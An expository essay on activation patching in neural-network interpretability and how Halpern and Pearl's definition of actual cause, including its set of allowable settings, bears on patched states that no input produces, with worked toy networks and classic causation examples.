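# Unreachable activation states in patching experiments and Halpern's allowable settings

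## Causal models, contingencies and activation patching

Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. An experimenter runs a network on one input, stores some of the intermediate numbers (the activations), and then runs the network on a second input with the stored numbers copied into the same place. If the output changes, that part of the network presumably matters for the behaviour being studied. But the copied numbers come from one run and the numbers around them from another, so together they can form an internal state that no input produces. A network may respond to such a state in ways that have little to do with its ordinary operation.

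Theories of causation face a related problem. To decide whether one event caused another, people ask what would have happened without the first, and sometimes they also have to imagine other changes to the situation, not all of which are reasonable. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a formal definition of causation on such tests. In its 2005 version, the modeler can declare a set of allowable settings, the only situations a test may use. Declaring such a set looks like a natural way to exclude unreachable activation states from patching experiments. Whether it can do so depends first on how closely a patch resembles one of Halpern and Pearl's tests.

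### Causal models and interventions

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl use variables and equations to describe a situation. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. All other variables are endogenous, and each has an equation that determines its value from the values of the others. A causal model M consists of the variables, the values each can take, and the equations. In one example, X = Y + U. If Y = 3 and U = 2, then X is 5, whatever the value of another variable, Z. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so changing Y changes X, but forcing X to another value leaves Y unchanged.

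Halpern and Pearl mostly use models without feedback, where the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. In such a model, the values of the exogenous variables determine the values of all the others. Halpern and Pearl call the exogenous values the context, written u.

An intervention replaces the equation for a variable Y with a fixed value y and leaves the other equations unchanged. The formula [Y←y]φ means that φ, a statement about the values of variables, would be true after this change. (M, u) ⊨ [Y←y]φ means that the formula holds in model M and context u. For example, a forest fire breaks out (F = 1) if there is lightning (L = 1) or a lit match (ML = 1). Under the intervention L←0, the equation for F reduces to F = ML. If someone has lit a match, the fire still breaks out, so [L←0](F = 1) is true.

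The equations in a causal model encode general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires. Actual causation concerns a single episode, such as whether lightning started last June's fire. The answer always depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl accept that C may cause E in one model but not in a closely related one, and they think the right thing to argue about is which model describes the world better.

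### The definition of actual cause

The usual test of causation in law is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern and Pearl use two arsonists to show where this test fails. Each drops a lit match in a different part of a dry forest, and in what they call the disjunctive scenario, either match is enough to burn down the whole forest. Let ML₁ = 1 and ML₂ = 1 stand for the two lit matches and FB = 1 for the forest burning down. The forest would still burn down if either match alone were removed, so under the but-for test neither arsonist caused the fire.

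A more sensible test would ask whether the fire depends on the first match in a situation where the second arsonist drops none. Such a setting of the other variables, possibly contrary to fact, is a contingency. Most of the work in the 2005 definition goes into deciding which contingencies count. X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) under these conditions:

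- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **AC2.** One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w′]¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W′←w′, Z′←z]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the values that the variables in Z actually have.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

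Halpern and Pearl call this version preliminary because the final one adds the set of allowable settings, E. AC2(a) is a but-for test under the contingency W = w′. Z is meant to contain the variables in the process that leads from cause to effect, and W the remaining variables. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a cause as an event that passes the but-for test once one assumes some further, appropriate condition. The difficulty is in deciding which conditions are appropriate.

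For the first arsonist, Z contains ML₁ and FB, and W contains ML₂. If ML₂ is held at its actual value of 1, the forest burns whatever the first arsonist does. If ML₂ is set to 0, the fire depends on the first match, so [ML₁←0, ML₂←0](FB = 0) is true and AC2(a) holds. With the first match lit, the forest burns whether ML₂ is 0 or 1, so AC2(b) holds. AC3 holds because the candidate is a single variable. The first match is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so is the second. In the conjunctive scenario, where the forest burns only if both matches fall, ML₂ can stay at its actual value of 1, because removing the first match is enough to prevent the fire.

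AC2(b) is harder to motivate with the arsonists, because they play equal parts. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses another standard case, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. The model has a variable for each throw, a variable for each hit, and one for the shattered bottle. Under AC2(a) alone, Billy's throw would count as a cause, because the bottle's shattering depends on it in the contingency where Suzy does not throw. AC2(b) rules this out by requiring the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and "Billy's rock hits" is set to its actual value, 0. In that setting nothing hits the bottle, so it survives. Suzy's throw satisfies AC2(b), because her rock hits the bottle whether or not Billy throws. Halpern describes AC2(a) as a necessity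 condition and AC2(b) as a sufficiency condition.

One fact about AC2(b) matters a good deal for neural networks. If the contingency only freezes variables at the values they have anyway, Halpern and Pearl observe, AC2(b) holds automatically. It constrains only the contingencies that depart from fact. (Halpern's 2015 definition drops those contingencies altogether.)

### A network as a causal model

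A feedforward network, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, fits this format with almost no adjustment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small one:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂).

The input X is the only exogenous variable, so choosing an input means choosing a context. The hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are endogenous. The functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, which contain the trained weights, are the equations. The network is deterministic, and the order of the layers rules out feedback.

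Networks suit the theory better than forests do in one respect, because the equations are known and an experimenter can read or overwrite any variable. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives this as a reason to keep counterfactual theories of causation in interpretability research, despite their known problems. The experimenter still has to choose the variables, which could be neurons, layers or attention heads (units in a transformer language model that move information between positions in the text). Halpern and Pearl's warning that causal claims are relative to a model applies to this choice too.

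### Activation, subspace and path patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with a language model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The experimenter runs the model on a source input A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activation of one component. The experimenter then runs the model on a base input B, "The Colosseum is in", which the model would normally complete with "Rome", but replaces the component's activation with the stored one and lets everything downstream recompute. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are. Some papers call this operation an interchange intervention.

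Replacing a whole component is a blunt procedure. A good deal of evidence suggests that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with individual neurons. Researchers therefore often use subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction v of length 1, let act_A and act_B be the component's activations on the source and base inputs. Their projections p_A = v·act_A and p_B = v·act_B measure how far each one extends along v. The patched activation is

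act_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

The patched activation's projection on v is p_B + (p_A − p_B) = p_A, the source value, and its component perpendicular to v is unchanged from the base run.

For example, a component with two neurons might have act_A = (3, 1) and act_B = (1, 4). If v is the first axis, the patched activation is (3, 4), the same as patching the first neuron alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes patching any neuron as subspace patching along that neuron's axis. If v points halfway between the axes, the patched activation is (0.5, 3.5), and neither number appears in either run.

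*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which sends the copied value only along chosen routes. For example, the value can go straight from one attention head to the output while every other head keeps its value from the base run.

### A patch as a test of AC2(a)

The context is the Colosseum prompt, and φ is the statement that the model answers "Rome". The candidate cause is some component having the value x that it takes in the base run. An ordinary run of the model is enough to establish AC1, since it shows the component at x and the answer "Rome". In AC2(a), the alternative value x′ is the one from the Eiffel Tower run, and W is the set of components the experimenter freezes. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", φ is false, as AC2(a) requires. AC3 matters when the patch covers several variables, because the experimenter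 would then have to show that no smaller patch has the same effect.

In plain activation patching, the experimenter freezes nothing, so W is empty and a flipped answer shows but-for dependence. Halpern proves that a single but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition (2001, 2005 and 2015). A successful plain patch of one variable therefore satisfies the whole preliminary definition, including AC2(b). Path patching does freeze components, but at their base-run values, so AC2(b) again holds automatically.

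The verdict holds only for the context tested. Making the Eiffel Tower prompt the base and the Colosseum prompt the source is a different test and can give very different results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by the effect of patching in each direction. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For a task about identifying names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. Their explanation is that a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is the same dependence that contingencies reveal.

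The name task is also the best example of contingencies. The model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copies the right name to the output. If the experimenter knocks these out, other heads, called backup name movers, take over. Patching the name movers alone therefore understates their importance, much as removing Suzy's throw understates its importance because the bottle still breaks.

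Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a remedy directly from the theory of actual causation. They patch a set of components M and hold a set W of downstream components at their base-run values, so that W cannot compensate. With a as the base input and a′ as the source, the effect of the patch is

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)),

where Y is a score for the correct answer. They call the components in W witnesses, after Halpern's term for the contingency and alternative value that establish a cause. Without witnesses, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Averaged over sets of witnesses, the name movers led by 1.16 to 0.60. A score of 0.74 for the backups alone also suggests that these heads do some work in the intact model, so the comparison with a rock that never lands is a rough one. Nor did witnesses help everywhere. Pinning every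 eligible component lowered all three of the paper's measures of circuit quality on GPT-2 and on the larger model Llama-3.1-8B.

Witnesses stay at their actual values, whereas a knockout changes a component's value, which makes it the nearest thing in interpretability to setting ML₂ to 0. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' activations with averages over other sentences, then looked for the heads that carried the answer. Mueller argues that some causes may be found only in this way. If two neurons each suffice for a behaviour, patching either one changes little, so patching one component at a time will miss both. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact pattern, with both causes active at once, in a large language model, and that the known cases resembled the Suzy and Billy example.

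After a knockout, AC2(b) can rule out a component that passes AC2(a). For example, an idealised backup head contributes nothing in the base run but becomes active when the name movers are knocked out. Patching the head as well loses the answer, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) then requires the answer to survive when the head is returned to its base-run value with the name movers still knocked out. The head was idle in the base run, so the answer is lost again and the head fails AC2(b), just as Billy's throw did. This seems the right result, because the head could have produced the answer but did not do so in the base run.

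A complete check of AC2(b) has to cover every subset of W and every subset of Z. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If only these count as variables and one is the candidate cause, the others give 2¹⁴³ combinations, or about 10⁴³ runs. In Halpern and Pearl's main examples, one check is enough because imposing the contingency leaves the variables on the causal path unchanged. Components in a network often react to a knockout, as the backup heads do, and then one check is not enough. Patching studies seldom check AC2(b) in any form. Even the search over combinations of components that found the backup heads is no longer standard practice, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, because it does not scale.

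### Combinations that no input produces

Applying AC2(b) more fully would still not rule out unreachable states. A plain patch freezes nothing, so AC2(b) does not restrict it, however strange the patched state. Halpern and Pearl's causal models allow such states because each equation gives a value for every combination of values of the other variables, and AC2(a) lets the tester choose x′ and w′ freely from their ranges. This is harmless in the forest example, since one arsonist can easily stay at home while the other goes out. In a network, however, a single input fixes all the activations together. Whenever Asiaee's small network runs unpatched, H₂ equals f₂(H₁). If a patch copies H₁ from the source run while H₂ is frozen at its base value, then in general no input produces that pair.

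Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, notes that a network can attain only some of the vectors in its activation space, and that setting neurons to zero produces a vector it cannot attain. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) points out that if an attention head never outputs zero in normal operation, zeroing it also puts the later heads that read from it in unfamiliar conditions.

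Some evidence suggests that ignoring constraints of this sort distorts causal verdicts, though it comes from inputs rather than activations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to networks whose input features depend on one another, as a person's expenses may depend on income. In a case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP, treating the features as independent more than doubled the median number of causes, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious. The researchers used their own model of how the features are related to identify spurious causes, so the figure is only as reliable as that model.

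Similarly, patching an activation may change the output through a dormant pathway, a part of the computation that is inactive on natural inputs. Under the preliminary definition, the patched component would still be a cause, because the definition permits any combination of values, including combinations that no input to the network produces. This raises the question of whether a test of causation should be limited to combinations that inputs can produce.

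## How a patch can activate a pathway that no input uses

It is hard to tell which pathway a patch has used in a trained language model, because nobody knows in advance what most directions in its activation space do. Researchers have therefore built networks with so few weights that every state and output can be worked out by hand. In these networks, a patch can produce exactly the expected output through a unit that is inactive on every input.

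### Disconnected and dormant directions

A patch along a direction v can change the output as intended only if it meets two conditions. The source and base inputs must have different values along v, or the patch will replace a number with itself. The output must also respond to changes along v. A direction that carries a feature the network uses meets both conditions, but Makelov and colleagues noticed that a mixture of two unrelated directions can too, even if neither direction does alone.

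They call one ingredient causally disconnected and the other dormant, and define both for any subspace U of a component's activations. Here M(x) is the network's output on input x, and M[U←a](x) is its output when an experimenter sets the part of the activation in U to the value a. The value that another input x′ produces there is a(x′), and D is a distribution of inputs.

- U is **causally disconnected** if M[U←a](x) = M(x) for every value a.
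- U is **dormant** if M[U←a(x′)](x) ≈ M(x) with high probability for x and x′ from D, but some other value a makes M[U←a](x) substantially different from M(x).

Dormancy depends on D, so a direction can be dormant on one set of prompts and active on another. In the simplest case, the value along a dormant direction hardly varies over D, so copying it from one input to another changes almost nothing. The definition also covers a direction whose value varies freely within a range where changing it does not affect the output.

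Disconnected directions are easy to find in an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer that processes each position in the text separately). The layer computes hidden activations, which affect the rest of the network only through a matrix, W_out. If W_out v = 0, the direction v is disconnected, because changing the activations along it has no effect downstream. In GPT-2 small, W_out turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected.

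Now suppose that the source and base inputs differ along a disconnected direction v_disc and agree along a dormant direction v_dorm. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The troublesome direction is their sum, rescaled to length 1:

v = (v_disc + v_dorm)/√2.

Let d_A and d_B be the projections of the source and base activations on v_disc. The projections on v_dorm are equal, so they drop out of the difference between the two inputs along v:

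p_A − p_B = (d_A − d_B)/√2.

The patch adds (p_A − p_B)v to the base activation. Multiplication by W_out then removes the disconnected half of v, and the layer's output becomes

W_out act_patched = W_out act_B + ½(d_A − d_B) W_out v_dorm.

The last term does not appear in either unpatched run. Its size depends on how much the inputs differ along the disconnected direction, but it affects the output through the dormant direction. Patching along v_disc alone would not change the output, because W_out would remove the change, and patching along v_dorm alone would have almost no effect because both inputs have the same value there.

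The factor of ½ comes from mixing the directions in equal parts. If v made an angle α with v_disc, the factor would be cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°, so an equal mixture has the strongest effect. This matters because researchers often use an algorithm to find the direction. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching changes the output as intended. That goal does not favour a direction the network uses over a mixture like v.

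### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that takes a single number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ is 0 on every input, but changing it by 1 would change the output by 2, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

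Take x = 1 as the base input and x′ = 3 as the source. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, their projections are 1/√2 and 3/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0) to the base state. The result is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3, just as if the input had been 3. The same calculation gives the other patches:

| Patched part | Hidden state | Output |
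|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |

Every input gives h₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₃. The state (2, 1, 1) violates both equations, and it produces the output 3 only because h₂ is active. Patching h₃ also gives 3, and most people would regard that as the right patch, since h₃ is the unit that carries the input to the output. But the resulting state, (1, 0, 3), is also unreachable, because h₁ and h₃ differ. Patching h₁ gives another unreachable state, (3, 0, 1), and has no effect on the output. Unreachability alone therefore does not distinguish a patch that uses the normal pathway from one that activates a dormant pathway.

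The size of the effect does not separate them either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a formula for the effect of patching along any direction d of length 1. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, which records how strongly the output responds to each unit. To a first approximation, the effect is

(d · Δ)(w · d).

The two factors correspond to the two requirements that the inputs differ along d and that the output respond to d. In a linear network like this one, the formula is exact. Here Δ = (2, 0, 2) and w = (0, 2, 1). For v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, both factors equal √2 and the effect is 2. For h₃, the factors are 2 and 1, and the effect is also 2. Patching the whole state has an effect of 2 too.

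Patching along some other directions has a larger effect than patching the whole state. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. In this network it raises the output from 1 to about 5.2, although the source input gives only 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz show, again to a first approximation, that a training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will select such a direction. An effect larger than that of patching the whole state is therefore a reason for suspicion. In their simplest example of the illusion, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so patching the whole state has no effect, while patching along the direction halfway between them has an effect of ½. But this comparison would miss (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network, because its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole state.

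A more direct check is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch along what remains. If the effect largely disappears, the direction relied on the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues use this test on GPT-2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that h₃ also fails it. In the three-unit network, the disconnected directions are those perpendicular to (0, 2, 1). The axis of h₃ is not parallel to that vector, so it splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3.

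The objection is weaker than it looks, because the formula for a patch assumes a direction of length 1 and the remainder has a length of only about 0.45. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, the patched state is (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output is 3 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but by the patching formula it removes the discrepancy. However, (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, since its remainder points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. So the test cannot identify the suspect direction in this network, with or without rescaling. This is partly because the network has a single output, which makes every remainder point the same way, a limitation that an MLP layer with 768 outputs does not have.

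Wu and colleagues are right about the more general point that having a disconnected part is not a fault in itself, because nothing prevents the activations that inputs produce from having components in directions that later layers ignore.

### Two effects that normally cancel

Makelov and colleagues also describe the same mechanism in a different way. Alongside the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions, consider their difference. In the three-unit network, these are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The value along each one varies with the input, and the output responds to each. On an input x, the sum contributes x to the output, the difference contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x:

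y = x − x + x.

On this description, the network has two active parts whose effects cancel on every input, not a dormant part, and a patch stops them from cancelling by changing one of them. Patching the sum from input 3 into input 1 gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Patching the difference gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and patching h₃ gives 1 − 1 + 3 = 3.

The cancellation explains why patching a larger part of the network can have a smaller effect. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives the state (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, because the two contributions still cancel. By the formal definition, the plane that contains h₁ and h₂ is dormant. But the line along (1, 1, 0) in that plane is not dormant, because copying ordinary values along it changes the output. So even if patching a whole component has no effect, patching a single direction inside it may have one.

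The same thing can happen with single neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with four units and the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

where the network's decision depends on the sign of y. On every natural input h₁ = h₂, so these units cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. Let the base state be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision flips to that of the source, which would look like good evidence that h₂ determines it. But patching its twin, h₁, gives (3, 1, 1, 1) and y = 3, which moves the output the opposite way.

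This is the same mechanism with the axes rotated by 45°. The direction (1, 1, 0, 0) varies with the input but has no effect on y, so it is disconnected. The activation along (1, −1, 0, 0) is always 0 but would affect y if it changed, so that direction is dormant. The sum of the two directions lies along h₁ and their difference, up to sign, along h₂. Patching a single neuron can therefore activate a dormant direction in principle, although the paper describes such exact balance as unlikely in practical models. Two units would need incoming weights that are proportional, at least on the inputs that occur.

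No experiment on the three-unit network can show which description is correct, because both give the same output for every input and every patch. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels for its units are somewhat artificial, since a change of basis can exchange the roles of the suspect direction and h₃. Their argument against cancellation is about language models, where they think many strong features are unlikely to cancel almost exactly. They also expect to find a suspect direction in any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, even if the layer has random weights. If each such direction were a real part of the computation, nearly every layer would take part in nearly every task, but researchers usually find that only a few components matter for a given task.

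Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and say that a well-supported case in a language model would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues, which keeps the word. They also agree on the algebra. The patch combines values that never occur together on natural inputs, and that combination changes the output. Whether to say that the patch has found a cause or created one depends on how one defines "cause".

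### Adding a difference of averages

In the examples so far, the patch copied a value from one input. Another common method adds a vector computed from many inputs. To change a state from class B to class A, for instance, an experimenter can add the average A state minus the average B state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how this can activate a unit that is inactive for every natural example.

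The network has four units in one layer, h₁ to h₄, and three in the next:

g₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
g₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network adds the three units to get a score s = g₁ + g₂ + g₃, and a score above 0 means class A. Each class has two natural examples. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector to add is their difference, δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

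| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (g₁, g₂, g₃) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

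Adding δ turns both B examples into A, but in different ways. In case 1, the whole score comes from g₃, which is 0 for all four natural examples. g₃ turns on because δ subtracts 0.5, the average h₄ for class B, from an h₄ that is already 0. The result, −0.5, is lower than any natural value of h₄ and pushes g₃ above its threshold. In case 2, h₄ starts at 1, so the same subtraction leaves it at 0.5 and g₃ stays off. The score comes from g₁, which also produces the score for the first A example.

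Whether a patch has produced an unreachable state can depend on which layer one examines, as Case 2 shows. No natural example produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), so the patched state is unreachable in the layer where the experimenter made the change. One layer later, the state is (0.25, 0, 0), which the first A example also produces. Since everything downstream depends only on that layer, the rest of the network must behave as it does on that example.

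The paper suggests checking such patches by moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the A states (the set of all their weighted averages). Here the hull is the line segment between the two A examples, and both patched states move to its midpoint, the average of A. The score falls to 0, so the patch no longer turns B into A. The paper takes this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural range of states.

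But the average of A is a poor standard for comparison. Each A example scores above 0, yet their average scores exactly 0, and the network would classify it as B. It is the only point on the segment for which this is true. If inputs can produce only the four example states, the average is also unreachable. The check also rejects case 2, in which no silent unit turned on, so it does not distinguish the two cases. A patch may fail the check only because it landed on a bad average. The same problem can affect patches and knockouts, which commonly use averaged activations, because an average of reachable states may be unreachable or may behave differently from the states that went into it.

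### Patches that look harmless in one context

A patch can also produce the intended output in every test an experimenter runs, and still have changed how the network will respond to something else. The paper calls this a dormant behavioural change. Its example extends the same network with a third class, C, and a number c that comes from elsewhere in the network. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, c is part of the context. The network now computes three scores and chooses the class with the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

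A: g₁ + g₂ + 0.5g₃
B: 0.25
C: g₃ + c − 1.

After the patch, case 1 has (g₁, g₂, g₃) = (0, 0, 0.5). A and B tie at 0.25, so A wins as long as C scores no higher. C scores c − 0.5. If c is at most 0.75, the network chooses A and the patch seems to have worked. If c is above 0.75, the network chooses C.

The natural examples all switch to C at higher values of c than the patched network does. For the first A example, the score for C is c − 1, which exceeds 0.25 only when c is above 1.25. The same is true of both B examples, and for the second A example the threshold is 1.5. (The paper gives a correct but looser bound, saying only that c would not naturally lead to C below 1.) Between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network chooses a class that it would not choose for any natural example. The patch has turned on g₃, which has a small effect on the score for A and a larger one on the score for C, but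 the effect on C doesn't change the chosen class until c is high enough. In case 2, the patched state matches the first A example one layer later, so the two agree for every value of c.

The paper defines dormant behavioural changes as changes to a state that leave the behaviour the same in the contexts tested but not in all contexts. The worked example fits this definition only if we compare the patched state with the natural A state it is supposed to imitate, since the patch does change the behaviour of the original B state. We must also take the behaviour to be the class the network chooses, not the scores, because the score for C differs from the start.

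When the context is a single number c, an experimenter can find the threshold by trying a range of values. In a language model, the context includes the whole prompt, and nobody can test every prompt. The paper recommends testing patches in varied contexts and reporting how far the patched states lie from natural ones, measured only along directions that affect later layers.

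## Allowable settings in Halpern and Pearl's extended causal models

The preliminary definition of actual cause does not rule out patches that work through a dormant pathway, and it also gives the wrong verdict in some everyday examples. In both cases, the verdict depends on a combination of values that nobody would take seriously. Halpern and Pearl therefore let the modeler rule out such combinations.

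### The set E

An extended causal model is a triple (S, F, E). S specifies the variables and their possible values, and F contains the equations. Together, S and F make up an ordinary causal model. E is a set of allowable settings, each assigning a value to every endogenous variable. If these variables are X₁, …, Xₙ, then (x₁, …, xₙ) belongs to E when the modeler permits tests in which X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ. The settings do not include exogenous variables, so the same set E applies in every context.

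The tests in AC2 usually fix only some of the variables. A partial setting is allowable if at least one setting in E agrees with it. Suppose a model has two variables, A and B, and E contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Then A = 1 is allowable by itself, because (1, 1) agrees with it, but A = 1 together with B = 0 is not.

The final definition restricts AC2(a) and AC2(b) to allowable settings and leaves AC1 and AC3 unchanged. If E contains every setting, the final definition reduces to the preliminary one.

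A smaller E makes AC2(a) harder to satisfy, because AC2(a) requires a setting in which the effect φ fails to occur. It makes AC2(b) easier to satisfy, because φ must then hold in fewer settings. Disallowing a setting can therefore turn a cause into a non-cause or a non-cause into a cause.

### The noise that delays Suzy's throw

In the first example, a noise makes Suzy throw her rock slightly late, though still before Billy. Let N = 1 if there is a noise. H₁, H₁.₅ and H₂ record whether a rock hits the bottle at the time Suzy would normally have hit it, slightly later, and at Billy's time. BS₁, BS₁.₅ and BS₂ record whether the bottle has shattered by then. Halpern and Pearl do not write out the equations, but the story suggests these, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

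H₁ = ST ∧ ¬N,  BS₁ = H₁
H₁.₅ = ST ∧ N ∧ ¬BS₁,  BS₁.₅ = BS₁ ∨ H₁.₅
H₂ = BT ∧ ¬BS₁.₅,  BS₂ = BS₁.₅ ∨ H₂

Suzy and Billy both throw (ST = BT = 1) and there is a noise, so the bottle shatters at the intermediate time. Intuitively, the noise delayed the shattering but did not cause it, since the bottle would have shattered anyway. Under the preliminary definition, however, the noise counts as a cause of the shattering. Suppose the tester sets N to 0 and holds BS₁ and H₂ at 0. Suzy's rock now hits on time, but the bottle stays whole because BS₁ is fixed. Billy's rock never hits, and BS₂ = 0. This satisfies AC2(a), and AC2(b) holds automatically because BS₁ and H₂ keep their actual values.

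This verdict depends on a scenario in which the bottle survives a direct hit. (The paper describes the case with N = 1, apparently a slip for N = 0.) Halpern and Pearl let the modeler decide whether to consider such a scenario. They think the noise ought to be a cause if the modeler considers it. A modeler who doesn't can disallow every setting in which H₁ = 1 and BS₁ = 0.

The paper does not treat this solution carefully enough. The tester imposed only N = 0, BS₁ = 0 and H₂ = 0, and the equations then produced H₁ = 1. The imposed values are allowable under the rule for partial settings, because E contains settings that combine them with H₁ = 0. The test is excluded only if the modeler checks the complete state that results. Halpern's later papers differ on which state to check. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, replaces E with an ordering by normality and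 requires only that some sufficiently normal state contain the imposed values. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, looks at the state that results from imposing them.

Even then, the noise remains a cause under the equations above. Instead of fixing BS₁, the tester can hold H₁ at 0, so that Suzy throws on time and misses. The bottle again survives, and no rock has hit it without shattering it. The modeler has to disallow this setting too.

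The example matters for patching because the tester held variables only at their actual values, as path patching does. AC2(b) places no limit on such tests, but E can exclude them.

### The loan shark and the plant

In the next example, a machine at a factory cuts off Fred's finger (FS = 1). Surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works (FF = 1). The accident does not seem to be a cause of the finger working, and it does not count as one under the preliminary definition, because the finger would have worked anyway.

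The next version of the example adds Larry, a loan shark who might have been waiting outside (LL = 1) to cut off Fred's finger (LC = 1) and throw it away. Larry was not there, but if he had been, the accident would have saved the finger, because Fred would have been on his way to hospital. The equations are LC = LL ∧ ¬FS and FF = ¬LC. In the contingency LL = 1, the finger works if and only if the accident happens. The accident therefore becomes a cause of the finger working, even though Larry was absent.

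If Larry is purely imaginary, the modeler can disallow every setting with LL = 1. If people in Fred's position often lose fingers this way, Halpern and Pearl think it more reasonable to allow those settings and accept the verdict. In the 2001 version of the paper, they worried that including or omitting Larry turned a question of degree into an all-or-nothing decision. They suggested ranking states by how surprising they were, but the set E makes the decision all-or-nothing again.

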